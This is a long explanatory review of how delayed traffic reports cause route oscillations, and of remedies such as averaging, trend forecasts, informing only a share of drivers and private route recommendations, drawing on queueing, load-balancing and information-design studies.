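The 2018 paper also lets the arrival rate rise and fall, as it does in most real services. Small variations barely change the critical window unless they repeat at exactly twice the frequency of the swing. In the example, a 20% variation at that frequency shifted the critical window by only 0.07. This suggests that the analysis would still hold under modest changes in demand, although a rush hour is a much larger change.

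Hospitals have a reason to publish average waits that is unrelated to oscillation. Patients need different treatments and staff do not see them in order of arrival, so the latest patient's wait is a poor guide to the next one's. Publishing these averages may still cause oscillations. According to Pender and colleagues, an empirical study by Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2015) showed that it did so between US hospitals. This is evidence from a working service rather than a traffic model, but emergency departments differ from roads in many ways.

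### What an average leaves out

The main objection to averaging is that it obscures recent changes. Suppose one road normally takes 15 minutes and another takes 20. An accident at 8:00 raises the first road's travel time to 30 minutes, and the road clears at 8:30. A service that reports the average over the past hour, with no measurement lag, would keep recommending the first road until 8:20, when its average passes 20 minutes. It would then send drivers to the second road until 9:10, 40 minutes after the first road cleared. If the data are also 15 minutes old, the service wouldn't start diverting drivers until 8:35, when the first road is already clear.

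A recursive filter with a time constant of 30 minutes would do better than the hourly average, even though the readings in both have the same average age. Without measurement lag, the filter would start warning drivers at 8:12 and stop at 8:49. Reporting only the latest reading would still be much better, because it would be right throughout.

The two-road model cannot measure this cost because nothing unexpected happens on either road, so long windows look better in the model than they would on a road with accidents. The grid simulations include random surges, and averaging did harm in them when the data were fresh.

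### Smoothing and anticipation on a freeway

Davis used a recursive filter to smooth the published travel times in his simulation of a freeway with a broken-down car and a slower bypass. Each time a car finished a route, the filter updated the published figure, giving the car's travel time a weight of 0.1. He chose this weight as a compromise between confusing drivers with wild fluctuations and giving them outdated figures. Despite the smoothing, the oscillations persisted in every variant in which congestion led drivers to use the bypass.

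This result shows that light smoothing is not enough, but it is not evidence against averaging over long periods. With up to 1,700 cars an hour entering the simulation, ten cars finish the freeway in roughly half a minute. A filter covering such a short time left swings of about 1,000 seconds almost unchanged.

Davis then tried a forecast based on the number of cars on the freeway, which was available to the simulated service without delay. When a car set out, the service recorded how many cars were on the freeway. When the car arrived, the service checked whether its trip had taken longer than the bypass. It kept two averages of the starting counts, one for trips slower than the bypass and one for the others. New drivers took the bypass if the current count was above the midpoint between these averages.

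Averaging the reported travel times removed the large swings. On a 3-kilometre route, the count settled near 23 cars, and the average trip took 109 seconds on the freeway and 120 on the bypass. On an 8-kilometre route, the averages were 287 seconds on the freeway and 320 on the bypass. The method could not prevent a jam when inflow was very high, because only drivers in the right-hand lane could leave the freeway. Nearly all of those drivers took the bypass, but the freeway trip still took 157 seconds.

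The improvement came partly from damping the swings and partly from changing how traffic divided between the routes. Drivers on the bypass had slower trips than freeway drivers, so the result was not a Wardrop equilibrium, since some of them could have gained by switching. Davis traced this to an abrupt jump in the freeway travel time. When he closed the bypass and raised the inflow from 455 to 460 cars an hour per lane, the freeway went from flowing freely to being congested. No steady state in between would have made the two routes equally fast.

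Davis therefore replaced the broken-down car with a slow zone at the end of the freeway, where the travel time rises gradually with traffic. When drivers had to slow to 10 metres per second in this zone, the forecast took less than an hour to bring the freeway travel time almost exactly to the bypass's 320 seconds. This is better evidence that anticipation can stabilise traffic at its equilibrium. However, the filter used travel times from completed trips while the forecast used current counts, so comparing them does not separate the benefit of forecasting from that of fresher measurements.

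### Announcing the rate of change

A simpler forecast extends the current trend in a straight line. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (Novitzky, Pender and colleagues, 2019) models customers who are told each queue's length plus a weight δ times its rate of change. If a queue has 6 people and is growing by 2 people per minute, customers are told 7 when δ is half a minute. The information is delayed because customers must then travel to the queue they have chosen.

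The best weight is much smaller than the one that would extend the trend over the whole journey to cancel the delay. For the example with a = 1 and b = 5, solving the paper's equation gives a best weight of about 0.078, roughly a fifth of the original critical delay. This weight raises the critical delay from 0.36 to 0.40. Above a weight of about 0.14, the queues are less stable than without the extra information, and above 0.2 they are unstable however short the delay.

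Unlike averaging, including the rate of change makes the information more current, but it also enlarges the swing in the announcement by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\omega^2\delta^2}$. With a weight of 0.36, the swing at the original critical delay would look twice as large as it is, and customers would overreact to it. Beyond the limit of 0.2, which is 1/b, a sudden difference in how fast the queues grow sends so many customers to the slower-growing queue that an even larger difference appears one delay later, and the difference keeps growing with each delay.

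The extra information can still reduce the oscillations when it cannot stop them. Novitzky and colleagues found that no weight could stabilise the queues at a delay of 0.5, but a weight of about 0.11 made the oscillations smallest. The best weight depends on the delay, so a service would have to know the delay fairly accurately.

On the two roads with an inflow of 1.1, the same method would achieve very little, because a straight line is a poor forecast of an oscillation that is about to reverse. By calculation from the model, the best weight raises the critical delay from 5.5 to only 5.8, compared with 20.6 for a moving average over 50 time units.

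### Forecasting compared with smoothing

Smoothing makes drivers respond less to old information. A forecast is meant to remove the delay, so it can also tell drivers about a new accident. To prevent overreaction, though, it has to account for how drivers will respond to it, as Kaysi noted. If a service predicts that a road will be empty in 20 minutes and every driver believes it, they will fill the road. Davis avoided this problem by learning from the outcomes of earlier trips, in which drivers had already responded to the service's advice.

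Averaging reduces measurement errors as well as swings. A forecast based on the rate of change enlarges errors, because a small mistake in two successive counts can look like a steep trend. Averaging also needs only past travel times, which can come from cars that finish the route, whereas a forecast that relies on current counts needs detectors or connected cars along the whole route.

Forecasting is therefore the better choice where a service can count the cars on each road and learn how those counts affect travel times. Averaging is easier to introduce, but the calculations for the two roads suggest that it helps only when the averaging period is long. It suits roads where conditions change slowly and drivers have to commit to a route long before they reach the traffic.

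### The equilibrium stays where it was

Averaging does not change the equilibrium, because in steady traffic the average equals the latest reading. Pender and colleagues confirm this for their queues. With 10 arrivals per unit of time and an average service time of 1 unit, the equilibrium is 5 customers in each queue, whether people see a plain delayed report or a moving average. Announcing the rate of change also leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because the rate is zero once the queues have settled.

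On a real road, demand changes during the day, and the equilibrium changes with it. The logit rule depends only on the difference between the reported travel times. If the morning rush slows both roads equally, the averages lag equally and drivers still see the right difference. If one road fills up first, the report is wrong for as long as the difference keeps changing. For example, if the difference grows by one minute every ten minutes, an average over the past hour shows the difference from half an hour ago, which is three minutes too small.

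If demand is steady and trips take less time after a city switches to averaged reports, the improvement must come from smaller swings in traffic, because averaging does not improve the equilibrium.

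## Informing only some drivers as a way to damp the swing

A navigation service can also leave the traffic report unchanged and give it to fewer drivers. Unlike averaging, this does not make the data older. But the other drivers know less about the roads, and how much this matters depends on how they choose their routes.

### A weaker response to equally old data

Krall and colleagues add the informed share f to their two-road model by letting that fraction of drivers follow the logit rule, while the rest split evenly:

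$$\text{inflow to road 1}=\text{total inflow}\times\left(f\,p_1+\frac{1-f}{2}\right)$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of informed drivers who choose road 1. The second term does not depend on the report, so only the informed drivers react to an imbalance. The response strength falls from b to fb, and the delay stays at τ:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-a\,x(t)-f\,b\,x(t-\tau)$$

Small imbalances die out at every delay if the response strength, now fb, is no larger than the clearing rate a, that is, if f is no larger than a/b. At an inflow of 1.1, this limit is 0.307/0.506, or about 0.61. If no more than about 61% of drivers use the report, the equilibrium stays stable even when the report is hours old. Above that share, the formula for the critical delay still applies, with fb in place of b.

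| Informed share | Response strength | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.506 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.456 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 0.405 | 9.2 |
| 70% | 0.354 | 14.8 |
| 60% | 0.304 | none |

Withholding the report from a fifth of drivers therefore stabilizes traffic slightly more than averaging over 20 time units, which raised the critical delay to 8.2. On identical roads, every reduction in f also raises the critical delay, whereas averaging over a short window can reduce stability.

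The limit falls quickly as traffic gets heavier, from 87% at an inflow of 1.02 to 32% at 1.2. It reaches zero at full capacity, because imbalances no longer clear by themselves. Even then, the critical delay is 1.57/f, so informing only a tenth of drivers makes it ten times as long. The limit is also lower when drivers are more sensitive, and is only 6% for drivers ten times as sensitive as in the table. But if they choose a route 20 minutes before reaching roads that take 10 minutes to drive when empty, traffic remains stable with up to about a fifth of them informed. A recursive filter needed a memory of more than four hours to achieve the same.

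A low informed share f also protects against large swings, which the critical delay does not cover. Even if every informed driver takes the same road, that road receives only (1 + f)/2 of the traffic. With a total inflow of 1.1 and an informed share below about 18%, the road receives less than its peak outflow of 0.65. If both roads start below the load at which outflow peaks, neither can then jam, however old or misleading the report is.

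One clear advantage of averaging over withholding is that it weakens drivers' response to fast swings but preserves their response to lasting differences, such as one road being longer than the other. Withholding weakens both responses equally. Averaging loses this advantage when the two roads are identical, because they have no lasting differences.

### Fewer informed drivers on a grid

The 5 × 5 grid is a better test because its central streets are busier than its outer ones. Krall and colleagues let the uninformed drivers choose at random among the shortest paths to their destinations, so nobody took a pointless detour. They measured the grid's capacity at delays of 1, 5 and 15.

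With a delay of 1, every reduction in the informed share lowered this capacity, because informed drivers were reacting to imbalances that still existed and uninformed drivers could not help correct them. With delays of 5 and 15, informing fewer drivers raised capacity until the share reached an optimum. Below the optimum, capacity fell again because too few drivers knew to avoid the busy centre. At a delay of 15, the grid could carry more traffic with nobody informed than with everybody informed.

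This last result shows that an old enough report can be worse than none, even where streets differ. But informing an intermediate share of drivers worked better than informing none.

### Identical roads make information look worthless

Drivers who choose between two identical roads by coin toss already split traffic evenly. With nobody informed, the roads can therefore carry their full capacity, however delayed the information would be. Part of the case for withholding information thus comes from the model's assumption that the roads are identical.

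Krall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with one road that takes twice as long to drive when empty. Both roads reach their peak outflow at the same load, but the peak is 0.32 for the slow road and 0.65 for the fast one, or 0.97 in total. Uninformed drivers still split evenly between the roads, so the slow one jams once the total inflow exceeds 0.65, and a third of the capacity goes unused. If every driver has a current report, the limit rises to about 0.94.

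Old reports are less useful, but they still show which road is slower. For the model with β = 1, the next table gives the highest inflow at which small imbalances die out no matter how old the report is.

| Informed share | Highest inflow that is stable at every delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 |
| 35% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.71 |

The best share of informed drivers is around 35%. Below that, too many people take the slow road by chance, and above it, the informed drivers overreact. Krall and colleagues also found that an intermediate share worked best when they simulated these two roads with delayed information. The informed share also changes how traffic divides between unequal roads at equilibrium, so the benefit comes partly from a better division and partly from weaker swings.

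Information can be useful even on identical streets if vehicles arrive at random. Krall and colleagues joined the opposite edges of their grid so that it no longer had a centre or an outer rim. Informing fewer drivers still increased congestion when the report was fresh, because fewer drivers knew to avoid streets that had filled up by chance. When the report was old, informing fewer drivers could reduce congestion.

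### Uninformed drivers do not toss coins

Commuters without a traffic report usually know something about the roads. *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter’s Route Choice Habitual Behavior* cites psychological research showing that people make a choice automatically after repeating it often in a stable situation. A driver who takes the bridge every morning out of habit does not respond to that day's traffic, so habit damps a swing as well as random choice does.

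Habit can be much better than random choice at dividing traffic between unequal roads. If two thirds of the uninformed drivers habitually took the faster road in the example above, the roads could carry their full capacity of 0.97 with nobody informed. The intermediate optimum would disappear, and under steady conditions the report would be useless again. The optimum of 35% therefore depends on the uninformed drivers not knowing that one road is normally faster, which is plausible for tourists but not for commuters. Commuters need a report mainly when something unusual happens, and they are the most likely to take a road out of habit when it has just closed.

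In the model in *Navigation systems in traffic networks* (Frasca, 2023), uninformed drivers keep to a fixed split. In one example, they divide 67 to 33 between routes with capacities of 1,200 and 600 vehicles an hour, almost exactly in proportion to capacity. If the product of demand, informed share and drivers' compliance with the advice is below a limit set by the roads, traffic on routes of equal length and free-flow speed returns to equilibrium from any starting point, whatever the delay. This supports the idea that a low enough informed share makes delay harmless, without requiring anyone to choose at random.

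Copying is more of a problem. Suppose a fraction c of the uninformed drivers copy the informed ones, perhaps by following the car in front or asking a colleague. The share of drivers who respond to the report is then f + (1 − f)c, and the copiers respond even later than the people they copy. With half of the drivers informed at an inflow of 1.1, stability is no longer guaranteed at every delay once more than about a fifth of the others copy them. If all the others copy, every driver responds to the report, as they would if everyone were informed, but the copiers act on older information.

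Drivers who copy each other can also overshoot without any official report. *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2008) describes players who each look at another player's route and may switch to it. If too many happen to look at players on the same route and all move there, they overshoot. In *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2024) model drivers who imitate the route preferences of earlier drivers. These drivers are much like those in their previous paper, where traffic swung between two highways forever.

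People copy less when they can see the crowding it causes. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) covers models in which people choose one after another and learn from earlier choices. If an option gets worse in proportion to the number of people who have taken it, they end up alternating between the options instead of all choosing the same one. But a driver who copies the route a colleague took half an hour ago cannot see how many others have done the same.

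Drivers can also learn from their own trips. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) models people without an app, who remember the latest travel time on each route they have tried and tend to choose the fastest. App users and non-users can end up on different routes, which may increase total travel time. Commuters who learn only once a day cannot amplify a swing that lasts an hour, but they may start a slower swing from day to day.

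*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes such a daily swing among 50 AI agents that all used the same language model. The agents chose between two identical roads and saw only their own travel times from the previous five days. In one run, they split 29 to 21. Everyone on the busier road then switched, but only two agents on the other road did, so the next split was 2 to 48. The average trip took 96 minutes across the runs, compared with 60.8 for agents that chose by coin toss. The split among simulated drivers who gradually updated their estimates and chose by the logit rule was on average 6 percentage points away from even without a report. With a report, it was 44 points away and oscillated. Random choice is therefore a reasonable approximation for slow, varied learners but a poor one for drivers who all draw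 the same conclusion from yesterday's trip.

In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave all 20 agents in a group information but varied the message. About 70% of agents shown yesterday's travel times chose the road that had been less crowded. Only 4% did when a tip named that road and warned that others might switch to it. When everyone in a group received the same message, the average travel time was 71 minutes with the travel times and 95 with the warning. When 5 agents received the warning and 15 the travel times, the average fell to 65 minutes, because their choices partly offset each other. A service could in principle damp a swing this way without leaving anyone uninformed, but it would need to know how people respond to each message.

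### Old information in computing

The same problem arises when distributing jobs among servers. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models a bulletin board that shows how many jobs were waiting at each server some time ago. If every job goes to the server with the shortest posted queue, jobs pile up there while other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and notes that it occurred in TranSend, a network service whose queue lengths oscillated rapidly because it updated its load data only periodically. The developers solved the problem by adding each new job to the posted queue without waiting for the server's next update.

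Mitzenmacher's main remedy is to let each job pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter posted queue. He simulated 100 servers running at 90% of capacity, with a job's average processing time as the unit of time. Jobs that chose one server at random spent an average of 10 units in the system, including the wait. Comparing two servers reduced this to 3.23 units when the posted queue lengths were 1 unit old, 4.94 when they were 5 units old and 6.74 when they were 10 units old. Sending every job to the shortest posted queue was worse than choosing at random, even when the posted lengths were only slightly out of date.

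Comparing two servers works because it limits how many jobs are assigned using the same information about a server. Each server appears in only 2% of the random pairs, so even one that looks empty receives at most twice the average number of new jobs. Comparing three servers raises this limit to three times the average, and Mitzenmacher found that this performed worse than comparing two over a wide range of delays. With very old data, choosing a single server at random was best.

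The method doesn't carry over to two roads, because comparing two random options would mean comparing all of them. It could work in a city with many alternative routes, although both routes in a random pair might be bad.

Mitzenmacher also tested a setup closer to informing only some drivers. Most jobs compared two servers, but a fraction checked the whole board and joined the shortest posted queue. The table shows the average time in the system across all jobs.

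| Share of jobs using the whole board | Data 1 unit old | Data 5 units old | Data 10 units old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.23 | 4.94 | 6.74 |
| 1% | 3.21 | 4.95 | 6.81 |
| 10% | 3.14 | 5.21 | 7.37 |
| 25% | 3.20 | 6.07 | 8.91 |

Of the shares he tested, 10% was best when the data were 1 unit old, and zero was best when they were older. The jobs that used the whole board did not always benefit. With data 5 units old, they finished sooner than the others when they made up 1% of the total (4.67 units against 4.96), but later when they made up 10% (5.53 against 5.18). Self-interest would therefore favor using the whole board as long as few other jobs did, even though this slightly raised the average time for all jobs.

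The swings were also much weaker when jobs were assigned using data of different ages. Mitzenmacher gave each job data of a random age, drawn from an exponential distribution, which produces many recent readings and a few very old ones. All of his strategies, including sending every job to the shortest posted queue, then performed far better than with data of a single fixed age.

In the two-road model, when the imbalance is small, drivers with reports of different ages together respond as if everyone saw an average of those reports. If the ages follow an exponential distribution, this average is the recursive filter applied to current data, which cannot start a swing by itself. Drivers who live at different distances from the roads have different information delays, so a model with a single delay probably exaggerates the swing.

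Herding remains a problem in much faster systems. *PSP* (2026), a paper on packet routing in data centres, describes how queue data only microseconds old can turn small fluctuations into lasting oscillations. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) notes that dispatchers working separately can all send their jobs to the same shortest queue. Competing navigation services could likewise send their drivers to the same route, and a service that informs fewer of its own users cannot make its rivals do the same.

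*Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) studies a case closer to commuting, in which customers need 100 minutes to reach either of two service stations running at 99% of capacity. If every customer heads for the queue that is shorter at departure, the average number of customers in the system is nearly three times as high as with no travel time. The paper instead sends each customer to the shorter queue with a probability of 55% and otherwise to the longer one, which is equivalent to informing a tenth of the customers and letting the rest toss a coin. The regular swings disappeared, and the average number of customers was only about 11% higher than with no travel time.

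In this system, the best share of customers to inform is small but not zero. Customers arrive at random and some take longer to serve, so one queue can grow by chance, and a busy server does not work faster when its queue is longer. The difference lasts a long time if too few customers respond to it, but if too many do, enough are on their way to overfill the other queue before the first one arrives. The upper bound that He and colleagues derive for the imbalance has one term for each of these effects. The bound is lowest when the extra fraction sent to the shorter queue is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the journey time, provided that waiting times grow in step with journey times. If both become four times as long, the service should steer about half as many customers.

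## How the informed share changes the equilibrium

Unlike averaging the report, withholding it from some drivers also changes the equilibrium. This change occurs even when the report has no delay, and it can make the average trip shorter or longer.

Pigou's example of two roads shows both effects. The wide road always takes 20 minutes, while the narrow road's travel time rises in proportion to its share of drivers and reaches 20 minutes only when everybody uses it. If the informed share f takes the narrow road and everyone else tosses a coin, the average trip takes 15 + 5f² minutes, rising from 15 to 20 as more people get the report. If the uninformed drivers take the wide road out of habit instead, the average is 20 − 20f(1 − f) minutes. It is 20 minutes when nobody has the report, 15 when half do and 20 again when everybody does.

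### A short road and a long road

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, model two routes that each admit a limited number of vehicles per hour. App users choose between them by the logit rule, based on current travel times, and the other drivers split in fixed proportions. If more drivers head for a route than it can admit, the rest wait on the access road. Toso and colleagues prove that traffic on the two routes settles at a single equilibrium from any starting point, so any lasting loss in this model cannot come from swings.

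In their example, the short road is 0.875 km long and admits 900 vehicles an hour, while the long road is 1.35 km long and admits 1,800. If $q$ is the number of vehicles per hour on a road, the travel times in minutes are

$$t_{\text{short}}=1.05+\frac{q_{\text{short}}}{150},\qquad t_{\text{long}}=1.62+\frac{q_{\text{long}}}{150}$$

Without the app, 33% of drivers take the short road and 67% take the long one, because people tend to prefer major roads when they know nothing about the traffic. At a demand of 1,500 vehicles an hour, the short road carries 495 vehicles and takes 4.35 minutes, while the long road carries 1,005 and takes 8.32 minutes. The average trip lasts 7.01 minutes.

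Suppose app users always take the faster road. As the informed share f rises, they all choose the short road until the two travel times are equal, at 6.34 minutes. The short road carries 495 + 1,005f vehicles up to that point, and it reaches the 793 vehicles that equalize the times when f is about 30%. Above that share, app users split between the roads so that the times stay equal, and informing more drivers has no further effect.

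The average trip is shortest at a slightly lower informed share, 27.5%, when the short road carries 771 vehicles. Beyond that, a driver who moves to the short road still saves time, but the other drivers together lose more. Informing 27.5% of drivers shortens the average trip by about 41 seconds, and informing everybody else lengthens it by only a quarter of a second, so a service would gain almost nothing by withholding the report here.

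When travel times rise linearly with traffic, as in this example, extra app users lengthen the average trip only if the road they switch to is also the faster one when empty. If that road is faster only because fewer people use it, informing more drivers does not lengthen the average trip until the road reaches capacity.

### More drivers than a road can admit

Running out of room is a more serious problem. When demand exceeds about 1,715 vehicles an hour, the short road reaches its limit of 900 before the travel times are equal, so app users keep choosing it. Let D be the demand, F the number of vehicles the short road can admit per hour, and r the fraction of uninformed drivers who take it. The drivers heading for the short road then number rD + f(1 − r)D per hour. Setting this equal to F gives the highest informed share at which everyone can enter:

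$$f_{\max}=\frac{F-rD}{(1-r)D}$$

At a demand of 2,100, this is (900 − 693)/1,407, or 14.7%.

| Demand (vehicles per hour) | Highest informed share without a queue |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | no limit |
| 1,800 | 25% |
| 2,100 | 15% |
| 2,400 | 7% |

Higher demand lowers the threshold because uninformed drivers already fill more of the short road and each percentage point of app users represents more vehicles.

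If everyone uses the app at a demand of 2,100, about 1,286 drivers an hour head for the short road, but only 900 can enter. The queue on the access road grows by 386 vehicles an hour, although the long road could admit 985 more. The optimal informed share is exactly the threshold of 14.7%. The average trip then takes 8.5 minutes, compared with 9.2 when nobody has the app. However, a service that informed 14.7% of drivers every day would cause a queue whenever demand rose above 2,100.

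The queue grows without limit partly because the reported travel time leaves out the wait to enter the short road. If the app added that wait to the short road's time, drivers would start switching once the wait reached about 2.6 minutes, and the queue would stop growing. Whether a queue forms also depends on drivers' sensitivity, β. When β is about 0.17 per minute, a queue forms only if nearly everyone uses the app.

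Toso and colleagues checked the result by simulating individual cars for 15 minutes at a demand of 2,100, raising the informed share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At high shares, the short road filled up and fewer cars entered the two routes, as the model predicts, but the density of cars on the access road levelled off instead of growing without limit. Total travel time on the two routes fell at these shares only because fewer cars entered them. A city that measured only trips on the two routes would wrongly conclude that the app had helped.

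### App users and everyone else

Informed drivers may become worse off as their share grows if the information policy stays the same. Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, attribute this finding to Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan's 1991 paper *System performance and user response under real-time information in a congested traffic corridor*.

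Storch and colleagues simulated how app users and other commuters choose between roads. In their main example, 700 of 1,000 commuters have an app. One road always takes 1 unit of time. The other is faster while fewer than 700 people use it, but its travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic. Every day, app users give equal weight to their own experience and the app's figures, while the others rely on experience alone.

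When commuters were not very sensitive to travel time (β = 1.5), app users and other commuters used the congestible road in equal proportions. Above a β of about 2, app users filled most of the congestible road, and the others moved to the fixed-time road. App users had the advantage of receiving figures for both roads every day, so they occupied the faster road before the others found out about it.

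This separation cannot by itself lengthen the average trip, because travel times depend on how many cars a road carries, not on who drives them. Yet once the groups had separated, the average trip grew longer as more commuters used the app. The app must therefore also have changed the number of cars on each road or made it vary more from day to day. Variation on such a road lengthens the average trip. With 800 commuters on it, the average trip across both roads takes 1.56 units, and with 600 it takes 0.72. Alternating between the two gives an average of 1.14, compared with 1 when the road carries 700 every day.

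App users can also end up worse off than the others. When the congestible road had room for only 200 drivers, app users avoided it after a jam, so the app received no new data about it and kept showing it as slow. Eventually one or two of them tried it by chance and found it fast. About 70% of app users then switched to it on the same day and jammed it again. This cycle repeated every few hundred days. Outdated information causes the loss, so it is a case of instability rather than an inefficient equilibrium.

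Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, tested different informed shares in a much more detailed simulation. They modelled about 130,000 vehicles in a district of Fremont, California, between 2 and 8 pm, and calibrated the model with data from road detectors. Some drivers could reroute during the trip using travel times updated every minute, while the rest kept to routes calculated in advance. The researchers varied the share of drivers who could reroute in steps of 10 percentage points and ran each case three times.

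Traffic generally performed best, with shorter delays and queues, when 30–60% of drivers were flexible, and worst at 0%, 90% and 100%. Bagabaldo and colleagues also modeled congestion as an infection that spreads between road sections, and calculated the ratio of how fast it spread to how fast it cleared. The ratio was lowest when 40% of drivers were flexible, and was about 1.34 at 50% and 1.45 at 100%.

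The information in this simulation was nearly current, which suggests that crowding on side streets did more harm than outdated information, but the experiment does not separate the two. The inflexible drivers also had some knowledge of normal traffic, because their routes were calculated from the normal equilibrium. The range of 30–60% might not apply to a city full of visitors, or even to another district.

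### Recommendations that drivers have reason to follow

Withholding a fact that is the same every day may not work for long. In the example of Toso and colleagues, at a demand of 2,100, the short road is 2.6 minutes faster than the long one when the informed share is at its best value. Commuters who discover this will switch to the short road without an app, and the queue will form anyway. Withholding works for longer with facts that change from day to day, such as whether there has been an accident.

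Research on information design models this situation with a planner who knows the state of the roads and decides which message each driver receives. The drivers don't know the state, but they know how likely each state is and how the planner chooses messages. The planner can privately recommend different routes to different drivers, instead of giving some a full report and others nothing. Drivers will follow a recommendation if, given that they received it, they expect the recommended route to be at least as fast as any other.

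Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, give an example with two roads. The steady road takes 20 minutes when empty. In one version, the variable road takes 10 minutes when empty on good days and 26 on bad days, and good and bad days are equally likely. On each road, traffic adds 10 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use that road.

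With no information, 40% of drivers take the steady road and the average trip takes 24 minutes. If everyone knows what kind of day it is, all drivers take the variable road on good days and the trip takes 20 minutes. On bad days, 80% take the steady road and every trip takes 28 minutes. The average is still 24 minutes, so full information doesn't shorten the average trip.

The social optimum is 23.15 minutes. To reach it, the planner recommends the steady road to 25% of drivers on good days and 65% on bad days, and the variable road to the rest. A driver who is told to take the steady road can infer that a bad day is more likely, because more people get that recommendation on bad days. The steady road will take this driver 25.4 minutes on average, and the variable road would take 26.2. For a driver told to take the variable road, the averages are 21.3 minutes on that road and 23.8 on the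 steady one. Everyone therefore has a reason to follow the recommendation.

The recommendations work because they don't reveal what kind of day it is. On good days, the drivers on the steady road spend 22.5 minutes on a trip that would take 17.5 on the variable road. If they knew this, they would switch, and the average would return to 24 minutes.

Private recommendations can reach the social optimum only if the roads are uncertain enough. In the example, the variable road's empty travel time must differ from its average of 18 minutes by at least 6 minutes in either direction. If it varies less, private recommendations still beat full information but fall short of the optimum. Ambrogio and colleagues prove exactly when recommendations can reach the optimum for one origin and destination, assuming that travel times rise linearly with traffic, that the optimum uses every route, and that different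 ways of dividing drivers among the routes always produce different traffic on the roads. With two parallel roads that are equally fast on average when empty, recommendations can always reach the optimum. With three roads this is not guaranteed, because one road's condition may give information about another's.

### When only some drivers take part

Ambrogio and colleagues assume that every driver receives a recommendation. Zhu and Savla let only a fraction take part, while the others choose the route that is best on average. In one of their examples, a road takes 5 minutes when empty on 60% of days and 20 minutes on the rest. The alternative takes 25 and 15 minutes respectively. The table shows the average trip time in minutes, calculated from that example's travel times and recommendations.

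| Share of drivers who take part | Full information | Best private recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 25% | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| 50% | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| 100% | 23.7 | 21.9 |

With full information, it is best to inform about 17% of drivers, and informing everybody is worse than informing nobody. With private recommendations, the average trip never gets longer as more drivers take part, and the full benefit is reached when half of them do. Neither approach reaches the social optimum of 21.5 minutes.

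Zhu and Savla prove that this holds for any number of parallel roads if the planner fixes, for each state of the roads, the share of participants who are recommended each road. The planner can always give new participants the recommendations that match what they would have done anyway, so the old traffic pattern remains possible. For two roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, no other kind of private recommendation does better. But the planner has to know how many drivers take part and adjust the recommendations to match. The result does not extend to public messages, which can lengthen the average trip if too many people receive them.

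The planner may also care about something other than drivers' time. Wu and Amin (2019), in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, consider a city that wants to limit traffic on a side street. Their example has 10 units of traffic, taken here as 10,000 drivers. The main road takes 15 minutes plus 1 minute per thousand drivers on it. On the 30% of days with an accident, it takes 15 minutes plus 3 minutes per thousand. The side street takes 20 minutes plus 2 minutes per thousand, and the city wants at most 2,500 drivers on it.

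The side street exceeds this limit by 556 drivers on average if nobody learns of accidents, and by 750 if everybody does, because too many people then divert at once. The best signal reduces the excess to 400. This is possible once 13.3% of drivers receive the signal, and at that share the service reports every accident. With more recipients, it has to leave some accidents unreported so that fewer people divert. Above 25%, it reports only 53% of accidents, and adding recipients makes no further difference. If accidents happened on fewer than about 17% of days, the best policy would be to report none.

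In this example, keeping the street quieter makes the average trip slightly longer than informing everyone would. The trip takes 25.3 minutes if all drivers know about every accident, 25.6 if 13.3% of drivers receive the best signal and 25.8 if more than 25% do. Wu and Amin prove these patterns for two routes, assuming that travel times rise linearly with traffic and that drivers know the odds of an accident. Their result supports withholding information as a way to protect residents.

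### Who gains, and who wants to join

Withholding can seem unfair to the drivers who get no report, though whether they lose time depends on the alternative. In Wu and Amin's example, when informed drivers make up 13.3% of traffic, they need 24.1 minutes on average and the others need 25.8. If nobody had any information, everyone would need 26.1 minutes, so the uninformed drivers are still slightly better off. But they would save half a minute if everybody had the full report.

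The gap in travel time between informed drivers and the others can be larger where withholding information is more useful. In the example with a short and a long road, when the best share of drivers is informed, they save 11 seconds over the others at a demand of 1,500 and 1.7 minutes at a demand of 2,100, where too many app users would cause a queue.

Rotating who gets the report would even out these differences. Ambrogio and colleagues call a policy fair if all drivers with the same origin and destination have the same chance of receiving each message. Some people still have slower trips on a given day, but over many trips everyone can expect the same average. Rotation works better for recommendations about changing conditions than for reports about lasting differences. A commuter who gets the report one day in seven may soon learn that the short road is usually faster, and take it on the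 other six days too.

A related objection is that everybody will want the report if it saves time. Wu and Amin expect uninformed drivers to keep joining until both groups have the same travel times, which takes the informed share to at least 25% in their example. If the service prepares for this by making its signal less precise, the average trip rises only from 25.6 to 25.8 minutes, and the side street gets no more excess traffic than before. Private recommendations can also work when new drivers join, as Zhu and Savla show. But giving full reports to a limited number of drivers becomes less effective with each newcomer.

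Drivers do not always gain from joining the service, however. When an old report makes traffic swing between routes, the informed drivers can have the slowest trips, as in the half-hourly example. They might then leave the service on their own if they notice that it slows them down.

### Rival apps and trust

Competition is harder to deal with. At a demand of 2,100 in the example with the short road, a rival app that informs 20% of all drivers would cause a queue even if the other service told its users nothing. A rival app could also undermine private recommendations. On good days in the example of Ambrogio and colleagues, anyone told to take the steady road could save five minutes by checking a rival app that shows the real travel times. If everyone did this, the recommendations would no longer help. Ambrogio and colleagues leave competition between providers to future research.

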